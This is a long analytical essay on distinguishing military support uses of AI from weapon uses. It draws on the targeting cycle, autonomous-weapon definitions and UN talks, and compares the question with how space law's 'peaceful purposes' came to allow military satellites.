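# Where to draw the line between military support uses and weapon uses of AI

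## What counts as support and what counts as a weapon

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, forecast which engines will fail, move supplies, recommend targets, run cyber operations and guide weapons. Governments, AI companies and campaign groups disagree about which of these uses need special limits. Many of their proposals depend on a boundary between AI that supports a fighting force and AI that is part of a weapon. For example, a company might sell an army a model for analysis but not for firing weapons, or a group of states might ban weapons that choose their own targets without restricting intelligence software. A similar dispute in space law dates from the 1950s, when governments began to argue over what counted as peaceful use of space.

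A line between support and weapons has to settle which of three AI systems used in the same operation is a weapon. The first turns hours of drone video of a district into a short written summary. The second ranks the district's buildings by how likely they are to house an enemy headquarters. The third is inside a munition and steers it into one of those buildings during the last seconds of flight.

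*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys military systems and shows that all three have close counterparts in service or on sale. The American data company Palantir offers MetaConstellation, which merges satellite, radar and social-media data, picks out vehicles and structures, and answers questions in plain English. Israel's Gospel system uses drone footage and intercepted communications to suggest buildings, bridges and tunnels as targets. TAF Drones, a Ukrainian firm, sells a "last mile" module meant to keep a drone on its target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. It helps to know how a strike comes about before judging either the munition, which looks like the easy case, or the ranked list, which looks like the hard one.

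### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Military doctrines divide it differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several published versions into four phases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

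The cycle begins when a commander decides what the attacks should achieve, such as closing an enemy's supply road. Wargaming software can indirectly influence that decision, but Blanchard and Bruun judged in June 2025 that real help from AI at this level was probably more an aspiration than a fact.

The next phase is target identification, which much of the present argument concerns. Staff look for people and objects whose loss would serve the goals, list them, and match each one to a suitable means of attack. AI can help with each step. It can filter sensor feeds too large for analysts to watch in full. It can compare the data from one person's daily life with data from people already under suspicion, and nominate that person as a target when the patterns are similar. A chatbot can suggest which munition would destroy a given building. Software that maps critical infrastructure may also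 improve estimates of civilian damage, so some uses in this phase could spare lives.

During mission execution, the force finds the target again, confirms it and attacks. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. Other software shows which weapons are available and suitable. AI can also work inside the weapon. The Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, carries an image-recognition algorithm that its makers trained on more than 800,000 frames. In an emergency, the missile can lock onto fixed targets without the operator. Wood and colleagues calculate that those frames would make less than ten hours of video, and they doubt that this is enough training data for a weapon likely to kill a vehicle's crew.

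In the last phase, assessment, staff judge whether the strike did what the commander wanted. AI can help them estimate the damage and write the after-action report. If they find that the target still stands, they may put it straight back on the target list. In practice, the phases overlap, and staff move back and forth between them.

A military applies force only in the execution phase, but the decision to use force can develop in any earlier phase. Software can therefore play a large part in a strike without any connection to the munition.

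### Tools that advise and weapons that act

A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends actions, such as striking a particular target, to a person who decides. The idea dates from the 1970s. Blanchard and Bruun sort the functions of these systems into describing (there are six trucks in this picture), predicting (the column will probably reach the bridge tonight) and recommending (strike the fuel truck first). A system may do one or more of these in any phase of the cycle.

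An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human intervention. It works only in the execution phase. People decide in advance, and in general terms, what type of target it may attack, in what area and for how many hours. The weapon then finds a specific object that fits those terms. With a decision-support system, a person chooses the specific target. An autonomous weapon need not contain AI, and some writers count the landmine as one.

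The US Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025) distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Autonomous weapons "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", while semi-autonomous weapons attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. Critics have been arguing over this 2023 wording. President Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days from June to update the directive.

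The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that no international forum had yet agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. A United Nations group of government experts had been working on one for years. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a disarmament group's record of the talks, the chair had to answer concerns that the word "identify" would narrow the scope, presumably because a weapon would then have to do three things to qualify instead of two. The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, according to United Nations transcripts. The chair explained that the characterization depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's purpose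 or primary function. On that reading, a manufacturer could not take a weapon out of the category by describing it as an aid. The text is not backed by a treaty, and a UN conference in November did not produce a mandate to negotiate one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Some military uses of AI involve neither decision-support systems nor autonomous weapons, so two broader terms are useful. A support use is a military use of AI that informs or enables operations without itself applying force, such as planning supplies or summarizing drone video. A weapon use is one in which AI is part of the means that applies force, or selects and engages a target. Using a model to steer a munition is therefore a weapon use even when a person chose the target. The model is part of an autonomous weapon system only if the munition selects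 the target itself.

These terms describe uses of AI because a single model can have several. A general-purpose language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Its task depends on the user's instructions and data, and on the other software the user connects to it. In one afternoon, an officer could use the same model to summarize field reports, compare munitions, draft an order and write up the damage, which together cover most of the targeting cycle. Defense Llama, a military chatbot from the American company Scale AI, is an early example. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists its uses as command, targeting and the synthesis of reports. Scale AI has also promoted "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out actions in several steps. *The Pentagon’s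 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, finds no clear place for such systems in the Pentagon's categories.

### Four places to draw a line

The simplest line restricts what armed forces do with AI and leaves civilians alone. That restricts a great deal, including all three systems in the opening case and the program that schedules an air force's repairs. Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, saw nothing intrinsically concerning in militarizing AI, any more than in militarizing computers or electricity, but worried about particular applications, such as autonomous weapons and nuclear operations. AI is also dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military ends, or both harmless and hostile ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the gap between civilian and military applications is unusually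 small for modern AI, and that armed forces can easily repurpose civilian advances. Whoever enforces a line between users therefore has to monitor customers, because civilians and armed forces can use the same product.

A line drawn by function separates AI that informs people from AI that applies force. It puts the video summary and the ranked list on the support side and the steering model on the weapon side, which matches ordinary speech fairly well. It works less well for software that directs many weapons at once. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in July 2026, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software which merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself the weapon system, whatever drone delivers the explosive. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in the software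 commanding one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They add that this would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which does not quite match the definition. A program that ranks buildings for an officer to approve falls outside the definition because it engages nothing, but it plausibly fits the broader description because its rankings can lead to a kill. Much of the dispute about targeting software concerns programs like this.

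Others draw the line by who makes the decision, which makes the munition harder to classify. If an operator picked the building and the software only holds the course, the Pentagon would class the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. If the munition searches a district for anything resembling a headquarters, it is autonomous, though the hardware may be identical. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from such cases that the category can depend on configuration and orders as well as on design. On the UN chair's reading, by contrast, the category depends on capability alone, so a Patriot would seem to count as autonomous even while its crew operates it manually.

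A person's choice of target can become less clear as the battlefield changes. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones hunt them down one by one across the area, it is hard to say whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected.

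The ranked list raises a different problem for a line based on the human's role. An officer formally decides on each strike by approving it, but whether that approval amounts to a real decision depends on what the officer knows and has time to check. Human control here means a person's real ability to understand, decide on and stop a use of force. States disagree on how much human control they are obliged to maintain. The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with the "meaningful human control" that 42 states called for in September 2025.

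The last option is to draw the line by the harm that may follow. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does this within the class of autonomous weapons. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to ban those that target people and to confine the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus carrying soldiers may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon finds it, while a tank is much less likely to change in that way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would cover more systems. They would give extra scrutiny to any system in which machine learning is necessary to the function, brings risks such as misidentifying targets, and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force. The ranked list clearly meets that test, and the video summary might, if planners choose targets from it.

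Effect is the hardest of the four to apply in advance, because the same error can lead to harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Wood and colleagues point out that an intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool can make the same mistake; the difference in danger comes from what people do with the output.

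### Why space is the comparison

Space technology raised this problem earlier, since one satellite camera can photograph both wheat fields and airfields, and a navigation signal can guide a delivery van or a bomb. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 uses the word "peaceful" without defining it, and states went on to launch satellites for reconnaissance, communications and navigation for decades. Lawyers and diplomats came to distinguish militarization, the use of space to support armed forces, from weaponization, the placing or use of weapons there. This is close to the distinction between support uses and weapon uses of AI, and there is a long record of state practice to judge it against.

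The comparison has two limits. First, satellites are easier to monitor. They number in the thousands, and each follows an orbit that other states can track from the ground with radar and telescopes. An AI model is a file that someone can copy to a thousand machines overnight, and an outside observer has no easy way to tell a copy that summarises video from one that ranks buildings. Second, space law applies to a place, so the treaty covers an object because it is in space, whatever its purpose. AI runs in offices, vehicles and munitions, on land, at sea, in the air and aboard satellites, so a rule for AI has to define which uses it covers before anyone can ask whether a state has broken it.

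## How "peaceful purposes" in space came to allow military use

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and took effect that October. In *False start*, a law thesis on offensive uses of space, Wiggins (2024) attributes later disputes over the treaty's meaning mainly to its lack of definitions. The word "peaceful" has caused the most trouble. In the late 1950s, American and Soviet diplomats discussed "peaceful" use of space as use without armed forces. Today most spacefaring states take the word to allow nearly everything their armed forces want to do in space.

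### What the treaty contains

The Outer Space Treaty uses the phrase "peaceful purposes" in its preamble and in Article IV (United Nations, 2002). In the preamble, the parties recognize a common interest in exploring and using space for such purposes. Lawyers use a preamble to interpret a treaty's articles, but it creates no obligation by itself. The binding rules on military activity are in Article IV.

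Paragraph 1 of that article bars states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, installing them on celestial bodies, or stationing them anywhere else in space. Paragraph 2 requires states to use the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It forbids military bases, installations and fortifications there, as well as weapons tests and military manoeuvres, but allows military personnel to do scientific research or other peaceful work.

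Paragraph 1 applies to Earth orbit, where nearly all satellites are, but it covers only weapons of mass destruction. Paragraph 2 does not apply there. Neither a reconnaissance satellite nor an orbiting laser therefore violates either paragraph. *The "Peaceful Use" of Outer Space?* (Grunert, 2021) concludes that the treaty permits conventional weapons in orbit because it does not prohibit them. Grunert, a US Air Force lawyer, also points out that the same omission benefits Russia and China.

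Even the nuclear ban is narrower than it looks. The Woomera Manual is an expert restatement of the law on military space activity. *The Woomera Manual on military law in space*, an article by one of its editors in The Space Review, explains that the ban covers only weapons that are "placed", "installed" or "stationed", so it does not cover a ballistic missile that carries a warhead through space on its way to a city. The Manual's editors also decided that a nuclear device sent to deflect an asteroid would not count as a weapon, because of its purpose. In 2026, the chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons instead made the category of autonomous weapons depend on what a system is capable of.

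Article III of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to follow international law, including the UN Charter, in everything they do in space. Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence. The ban on force therefore applies in space however states interpret "peaceful purposes".

### The case for each reading

On the non-military reading, "peaceful" excludes all military use, whether or not it threatens anyone. The best evidence for this reading is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which also reserves a place for peaceful purposes only. It explains the term by banning any measures "of a military nature", such as bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests, and almost the same list appears in the space treaty. *Mitigating International Norms Through Contestation* (Persoz, 2023), a study of how the phrase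 developed in UN debates, found that American delegates wanted to model the space treaty on the Antarctic one, especially its ban on non-peaceful uses. The permission for military personnel to do research also supports this reading, because there would be little need for it if "peaceful" excluded only aggression.

Delegates' statements from the time mostly support this reading too. The Soviet delegate described the ban on using the Moon for military purposes as one of the treaty's most important provisions, and France and Belgium described the clause in similar terms. Hungary asked for a definition because some American officials took "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive, an interpretation Hungary called improper. Argentina and India each proposed reserving the whole of space for peaceful purposes, but both proposals failed. Persoz reasonably infers that the superpowers refused presumably because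 they thought the phrase required more than obedience to the Charter. The Charter already applied throughout space, so if the phrase had required nothing more, they would have given up nothing by extending it to orbit.

The non-aggressive reading permits any military use that does not breach the UN Charter's ban on force. Its supporters start from the ordinary meaning of "peaceful", since a country can keep an army and be at peace. Venkatachalam (2021), in *What Does It Take to Violate Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty*, explains that the lawyer Alex Meyer looked to the Charter, where "peaceful" ordinarily means non-aggressive. Gantt (2003), in *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses"*, adds that a right of self-defence implies a right to prepare for it, which would include putting defensive equipment in orbit before any attack.

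Supporters can also use the Antarctic comparison in their favor. The drafters of the space treaty borrowed examples from the earlier Antarctic text but left out its general ban on measures of a military nature. Kilibarda, in *Space law revisited (1/3)*, a 2016 article for the Red Cross, contrasts the clear Antarctic rule with the patchwork of rules for space. Because the space treaty contains specific bans, such as the one on weapons of mass destruction, it is hard to read a general ban on military activity into it.

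The case for allowing military use depends mostly on what states did after the Outer Space Treaty was signed in 1967. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter begins with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, but must also take account of later practice that establishes the parties' agreement on what the treaty means. A reading that seemed doubtful in 1967 can therefore become the correct one if the parties come to share it.

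One can accept military satellites without reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive". Bin Cheng's *The Legal Status of Outer Space and Relevant Issues* (1983) lists the definition of "peaceful" among the causes of "grave anxiety" in space law. Cheng thought that paragraph 2 of Article IV demilitarized every celestial body except the Earth and left the void between them open to military activity. On this view, a spy satellite is lawful because no binding rule requires it to be peaceful. Manfred Lachs, another early authority, held that all activity in space should serve peaceful purposes because that was the treaty's overall aim. Wiggins objects that Lachs was using the preamble to impose duties that Article IV does not contain. This seems right, because the preamble can help to settle an unclear article, but Article IV is quite clear about where its peaceful-use rule applies.

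### How the practice developed

The United States first proposed reserving space for peaceful and scientific purposes in January 1957, nine months before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. On 10 October, six days after the launch, the US representative to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, offered to join an inspection system for all launches without waiting for agreement on other disarmament questions. The Soviet Union would not treat space separately, and in March 1958 it proposed a ban on military use tied to closing military bases on foreign territory. The two sides disagreed about the conditions, but Persoz finds that all the active participants in these talks used "peaceful" to mean non-military.

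The United States changed its position because it wanted to photograph Soviet territory. According to Grunert, the Eisenhower administration's 1959 space policy stated that peaceful use "does not necessarily exclude military applications". The policy also ordered a study to find the definition that would best serve American interests. The first successful Corona spy satellite flew the following year. In December 1962, Senator Albert Gore Sr. told a UN committee that space should be used only for "non-aggressive and beneficial" purposes, and that any activity should be judged by whether it was consistent with the UN Charter. He added that there was "no workable dividing-line between military and non-military uses of space", a point many people now make about AI.

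Persoz found only two explicit American statements of the change before the treaty, Gore's and another in 1965, and none in the record of the treaty negotiations. In 1961, President John F. Kennedy had listed extending the Charter to space and reserving space for peaceful use as separate proposals, which suggests they were not the same thing. Persoz attributes the quiet shift to fear of Soviet missiles, combined with a wish to protect American satellites and keep a reputation for wanting peace. This explanation fits the change of policy well but fits the original proposal less well, since Washington made that proposal before Sputnik caused alarm.

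Other governments wanted a binding rule that would reserve all of space for peaceful purposes. By 1964, ten delegations had called for one, including the United Arab Republic (Egypt), which spoke for the 47 countries of the Non-Aligned Movement. They had already failed to get such a rule into the UN's 1963 declaration of space principles, which mentions "peaceful purposes" only in its preamble. In 1967 they got the rule only for celestial bodies.

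While the space rules were being drafted, the Soviet Union proposed an explicit ban on observation satellites, which the United States and its allies rejected (Kilibarda, 2015, *The Militarization of Outer Space and the Liability Convention*). The Soviet objection faded once the country had spy satellites of its own, the first of which flew successfully in 1962. Ten years later, the superpowers agreed to limit their long-range missiles in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Each needed a way to count the other's launchers, so each promised by treaty not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", which include the satellites the Soviets had tried to ban.

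This is very good evidence that states accepted reconnaissance from orbit, but weaker evidence about what "peaceful" means, because the binding clause does not apply in orbit. The Soviet Union could accept American spy satellites for Cheng's reason and still believe that "peaceful" meant non-military on the Moon. Much of the practice that writers cite for the non-aggressive reading has the same weakness.

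### Intelsat and Inmarsat

The agreements that set up the international satellite organizations are a closer test because their drafters had to decide what armed forces could do with a shared civilian system. Gantt reviewed several of them. Intelsat, which ran a worldwide communications network, took its permanent legal form in 1973. Its agreement distinguished ordinary public services, such as telephone and data links, from "specialized" services, and excluded "military purposes" only from the specialized ones. Armed forces sent messages over the public service. Gantt adds that government traffic was in practice indistinguishable from private traffic, so a wider exclusion would have been hard to apply. The European organization Eutelsat copied the arrangement.

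Gantt counts Intelsat as support for the non-aggressive reading, but the support is indirect because the operative agreement never uses the term "peaceful purposes". Where the agreement excludes military use, it uses the word "military". This may suggest that "peaceful" means something looser than "non-military", or only that Intelsat had no peaceful-use rule that the public service could have broken.

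Inmarsat is a better example. Governments created it to provide communications for ships, and after considerable debate they required it to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes", nearly the same words as in Article IV. Gantt argues that, to the extent navies used the system, their use suggests that the parties did not take "peaceful" to mean non-military. Gantt is right to be cautious, because a warship might use Inmarsat to call for medical help or to direct an attack, and many people would accept only the call for help as peaceful.

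The partners in the International Space Station faced the same question in 1988 and could not agree, so they let each partner decide what counted as peaceful in the modules it supplied. This kept the project going, but it meant that the same experiment could be considered peaceful in one module and forbidden in another.

### Japan changes its law

Japan interpreted "peaceful" as "non-military" for longer than most countries and gave up that interpretation in stages. In May 1969, the lower house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, resolved that Japan would develop and use space for peaceful purposes only, which the government explained as meaning non-military. The resolution went further than the Outer Space Treaty because it covered Japanese satellites in Earth orbit as well as any Japanese activity on the Moon.

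As satellites became ordinary equipment, the rule became hard to justify, because civilians could make calls by satellite but the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, could not. In 1985 the government decided that the forces could use satellites whose functions were already in general use. It kept the word "peaceful" but now allowed military use of what had become common in the civilian market. In 1998, after North Korea fired a rocket over Japan, the cabinet decided to build reconnaissance satellites, which it described as information-gathering satellites that would also help in disasters. Japan launched the first two in 2003.

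The Basic Space Law of 2008 wrote the change into law. It requires Japan's space activities to follow the Outer Space Treaty and the pacifism of the Japanese constitution, but it also makes national security one of the aims of those activities. This gave defensive military satellites a clear legal basis. Supporters of the non-aggressive reading can fairly say that Japan came to accept it. But since the treaty had never required Japan to keep its military out of orbit, the law can also be seen as ending a stricter rule that Japan had imposed on itself.

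### France, the Moon Agreement and the Woomera Manual

The best evidence about celestial bodies comes from the Moon Agreement of 1979. Article 3 repeats that states shall use the Moon exclusively for peaceful purposes, then separately prohibits any threat or use of force there, along with other hostile acts. If "peaceful" already meant non-aggressive, much of that second rule would be unnecessary. France seems to have noticed this problem. When it signed in January 1980, it declared that the article only reaffirmed the UN Charter's ban on force, although in 1966 it had described the equivalent clause in the Outer Space Treaty as a ban on militarization.

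No government objected to the French declaration. Scholars of space law disagree about whether that silence means anything, and this is one of their main disagreements. Persoz thinks it shows little, since many states had no space programme and few lawyers to spare, and those still interested in the agreement were arguing about lunar mining. Only 18 states had ratified the agreement by January 2022. The Woomera Manual does give weight to silence. It draws conclusions from states' inaction as well as their actions, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Woomera Manual and Military Space Activities and Operations* (2024), and a draft was discussed with 24 governments at The Hague in 2022.

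*The Woomera Manual on the International Law of Military Space Activities and Operations* (Beard, Stephens and Koplow, 2024) concludes that "peaceful purposes" in outer space means non-aggressive, and treats later state practice as decisive. It also rejects the view that celestial bodies are wholly demilitarized, and would limit the restrictions there to the activities the treaty names.

This conclusion is hard to dispute for orbit. American presidents from Jimmy Carter onwards have issued space policies that both endorse peaceful purposes and allow military or intelligence activity. In talks before China and Russia proposed a treaty against space weapons in 2008, delegates also accepted military uses of space, though some wanted "peaceful" to exclude weapons. The Manual's position is less secure for the Moon, because no army has operated there yet and there is no practice to settle the question.

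Persoz would give all this practice less weight, because states adopted the permissive reading out of fear of their rivals and not from an honest view of the treaty. This is a plausible account of how the norm weakened, since a state that sees a rival exploit a loose reading has reason to adopt it too, whatever it thinks the words mean. But it is harder to apply as a rule of interpretation, because states nearly always consider their security when they interpret a treaty about weapons. Persoz also cites the International Law Commission's more modest advice, which is to weigh practice together with the text and context and not to treat it as conclusive.

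### Does "non-aggressive" add anything?

Critics of the non-aggressive reading argue that it makes the word "peaceful" redundant. Article III already applies the Charter to everything states do in space, so if "exclusively for peaceful purposes" means only "in keeping with the Charter", deleting the phrase from Article IV would not change any state's duties. Lawyers usually try to avoid interpretations with that result. Grunert thinks American military activity in orbit is lawful but concedes that the US definition is broad enough to set "no meaningful constraint" on it.

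If "peaceful" excludes only what the UN Charter's ban on force excludes, jamming another country's communications satellite would generally count as a peaceful use of space, though few people would ordinarily call it that. The Lieber Institute reports that in more than sixty years no state has called the jamming of its satellite a use of force, although state practice makes an exception for satellites that warn of missile attack. Jamming might still break radio regulations or the Outer Space Treaty's duty to show "due regard" for other states' interests.

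One reply is that the Charter is stricter than the critics suppose. Just Security's *Balancing State Security and Peace and Security in Outer Space* (2025) argues that a state acting in self-defence may use only necessary and proportionate force, and that these limits are severe in orbit. Many satellites serve both civilians and soldiers, and debris from a destroyed one can threaten other countries' satellites for years. Even a state that has been attacked might therefore have no lawful way to use a destructive anti-satellite weapon except in extreme circumstances. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the non-aggressive reading leaves space lawless, but it does not answer the charge of redundancy, because the Charter would impose the same limits without the word "peaceful".

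Gore's original formula, "non-aggressive and beneficial", might have worked better, because a requirement of benefit would have added something to a ban on force, particularly alongside Article I of the treaty, which requires states to use space for the benefit of all countries. But the American statement of 1965 defined "peaceful" as non-aggressive and left out "beneficial". Blount, in *Peaceful Purposes* (Cesari, Blount and Salmeri, 2025), notes that some scholars still think the term must mean more than the general law on force, because states keep using it about space. They have not agreed on what else it means.

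A more practical defence is that a stricter, non-military reading would achieve nothing. Kilibarda (2015) questions the point of finding a ban in the treaties that almost no government, and none with a serious space programme, would accept. When China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, other governments complained about debris and danger but rarely called the test illegal, and Britain said it did not think the test broke international law. Because no court regularly rules on such questions, a reading that the space powers reject is unlikely to change what they do. But this shows only that the non-military reading is hard to enforce, since a treaty can forbid things that its parties go on doing.

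The best reply is that the rest of paragraph 2 adds a good deal to the Charter, even if its opening sentence does not, because it bans bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres whether or not anyone intends aggression. The critics are right about the opening sentence, but their objection matters less in orbit, where the phrase "peaceful purposes" never had binding force. There, the non-aggressive reading ended only an expectation, which many governments held in the 1960s, that states would eventually keep their armed forces out of space altogether.

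### What the phrase still rules out

On the Moon and other celestial bodies, both readings rule out the activities on the treaty's list, even when a state calls them defensive. An army could not build a fortified shelter there to protect its astronauts, or test a small weapon in an empty crater. The readings differ over military activity that the list does not mention. For example, a defence ministry might send a rover to survey lunar terrain for its own purposes, without building an installation, testing a weapon or holding a manoeuvre. Salmeri, writing in the same collection as Blount, would treat this as unlawful because military bodies may only support civilian activity there. The Woomera Manual's approach seems to allow it. The Manual's position shows that a ban on all military activity on celestial bodies is no longer universally agreed, although Salmeri describes it that way.

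The firmest prohibition in Earth orbit, Article IV's ban on nuclear weapons, does not depend on the word "peaceful". Reports in 2024 suggested that Russia might be planning to put a nuclear weapon into orbit, and the Woomera editor, writing in The Space Review, calls any such deployment a clear violation of that article. The non-aggressive reading of "peaceful" excludes the unlawful threat or use of force. It allows a satellite to photograph an airfield or guide a bomb to it, and it allows a conventional weapon in orbit as long as no state uses it, or threatens to use it, unlawfully.

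## What became of the line between military satellites and space weapons

Once states had accepted spy satellites, nobody could realistically ask armed forces to stay out of space. Diplomats who still wanted a limit settled for a narrower one that would let armed forces use satellites but keep weapons out of orbit. Bruce DeBlois of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told a Geneva conference in November 2002 that space was "militarized—but not weaponized". He thought few people would count communications, navigation or intelligence satellites as weapons, even though they make forces on Earth more effective. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published the talk in *Outer Space and Global Security* (2003).

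The volume's preface gives a similar line, saying that "peaceful purposes" is generally understood to include military activity but not placing weapons in space or targeting objects there. This reading is looser than the non-military one and stricter than the non-aggressive one, which lets a state keep a conventional weapon in orbit. It had wide support. In 2002, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 0 for a resolution on preventing an arms race in space, with only the United States and Israel abstaining. But no treaty contained this line, and the way the UN divides up its work on space made such a treaty harder to get.

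### Two tracks at the UN

The Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, set up in 1959, deals mainly with civil matters such as debris and the long-term safety of orbits. Disarmament bodies handle space weapons, chiefly the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which acts only by consensus, and a committee of the General Assembly. In a 2025 statement to the peaceful-uses committee, the United States acknowledged these "distinct mandates" but added that the committee's guidelines on debris also make space more secure.

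Disarmament talks have produced very little. An arms race in space has been on the agenda since the early 1980s, but American opposition blocked talks in the Conference on Disarmament from 1995, according to UNIDIR. The General Assembly has since created a working group on the subject, which meets in Geneva for two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the group struggled with procedure throughout its first session and got to substantive issues only in its second.

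Satellites that served armed forces, such as an air force's navigation satellites, were too military for the first track and not enough like weapons for the second, so neither produced rules on what they could help an army to do. The lack of rules probably suited the countries with the most satellites.

### GPS as a test case

The Global Positioning System (GPS), which the US military built and still runs, shows how broad the category of support satellites could be. Each satellite continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver picks up signals from at least four satellites and calculates its location from how long each signal took to arrive, without sending anything back. A bomb with a receiver can compare its position with the coordinates the crew loaded and move its fins to correct its fall.

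In the 1991 Gulf War, GPS and other space systems helped American forces navigate, communicate and guide weapons. Some called it "the first space war", Jessica West recalls in *We can’t ignore the militarization of space* (2024), an essay for the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares. Yet most states and analysts continued to treat GPS as support. Gleason and Hays (2020), in *A Roadmap for Assessing Space Weapons*, observe that people do not consider military satellites weapons, "although they provide intelligence and enable military operations".

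In practice, the line ran between the navigation satellite and the receiver, so a bomb's receiver and fins counted as parts of a weapon but the satellite did not. There are decent reasons for this. The satellite broadcasts the same signal whether a bomb or a delivery van is receiving it, and it cannot detect which. It also holds no information about the target, which the crew chooses.

An army under attack is likely to care more about what a satellite makes possible than about how it works. If GPS makes enemy bombs much more accurate, that army has good reason to jam it. The law of war lets a state attack an object that contributes effectively to military action, even if the object is not a weapon. Classifying GPS as support established only that putting it in orbit broke no rule or expectation about weapons, and did not make it safe from attack.

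The argument for GPS also applies better to some kinds of AI than to others. A translation model resembles GPS because it provides the same service to all its users without reference to any target. A program that ranks buildings for attack is different because it assesses particular targets, which a crew using GPS does itself.

### Four systems and six categories

In *International Perspectives on Space Weapons* (2020), Todd Harrison, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, sorts possible space weapons by where they start and where they take effect: from Earth to space, within space, or from space to Earth. He divides each group into kinetic weapons, which strike the target or explode near it, and non-kinetic ones, which use means such as radio waves, lasers or cyberattacks. By 2020, states had demonstrated three of these six categories: both kinds of Earth-to-space weapon,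 and kinetic weapons within space.

The table applies the scheme to four systems.

| System | Category | Why the label is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPS satellite | None | Its signal helps to guide bombs but does no damage itself |
| Jammer | Non-kinetic, in any of the three directions | Its effect usually ends when the operator switches it off |
| Repair satellite | None while it repairs; kinetic, within space, if it rams another satellite | The hardware is the same in both cases |
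| Orbital missile interceptor | Kinetic, usually within space | Its owner may call it a defence against missiles, but it could also hit satellites |

A jammer's category depends on where it is and what it disrupts. A truck-mounted jammer that drowns out commands going up to a satellite is an Earth-to-space weapon. A jammer on a neighbouring satellite works within space, while Gleason and Hays class a satellite that jams signals coming down as a space-to-Earth weapon. A ground transmitter that blocks GPS for nearby receivers doesn't clearly fit any category, because its signal doesn't need to reach a satellite. Gleason and Hays still list GPS jammers among China's and Russia's Earth-to-space weapons, presumably because the victim loses a service from space.

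Judging by effect gives no answer for a repair satellite that has not yet done anything. A spacecraft that can take hold of a broken satellite and refuel it can also take hold of a working one and push it out of orbit. Gleason and Hays leave out satellites that closely track and inspect others, even though an operator could use one to destroy another satellite. Had they judged by capability, they would have had to call a useful civilian machine a weapon, and judging by purpose would have required knowing what its owner intended.

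The interceptor is by far the clearest of the four. It exists to hit things at high speed, and Gleason and Hays point out that any interceptor able to hit a missile crossing space would inherently be able to attack satellites. People therefore disagree mostly about whether a state should have interceptors, rather than whether they count as space weapons.

Harrison concluded that space was already weaponized "by many definitions". DeBlois had said the opposite eighteen years earlier, and new weapons explain only part of the difference. *U.S. Weapons in Orbit* (West, 2026) recounts that the Soviet Union began testing orbital interceptors in the late 1960s and that the United States carried out an interception in orbit in 1986. Harrison counted weapons that states had only tested. DeBlois put more weight on whether states had deployed dedicated anti-satellite weapons, and thought that Russia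 and the United States had refrained from deploying them.

Governments have an interest in keeping the terms loosely defined. Nations often use them "to suit their own geopolitical agendas", according to Harrison's report, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In June 2020, the Pentagon declared in its space strategy that China and Russia had weaponized space, while American officials avoided the word "weapon" for their own systems in orbit. Harrison told Air Force Times that the odds of a treaty that could settle the definition were "slim to none".

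### The draft treaty and the missile tests

Russia and China had already proposed such a treaty, presenting a draft to the Conference on Disarmament in February 2008 and a revised version in 2014. The treaty would ban states from placing weapons in space and from threatening or using force against objects there. The 2008 text defined a weapon in space as a device there "specially produced or converted" to destroy, damage or disrupt objects in space, on Earth or in the atmosphere, or to harm people or the environment they depend on.

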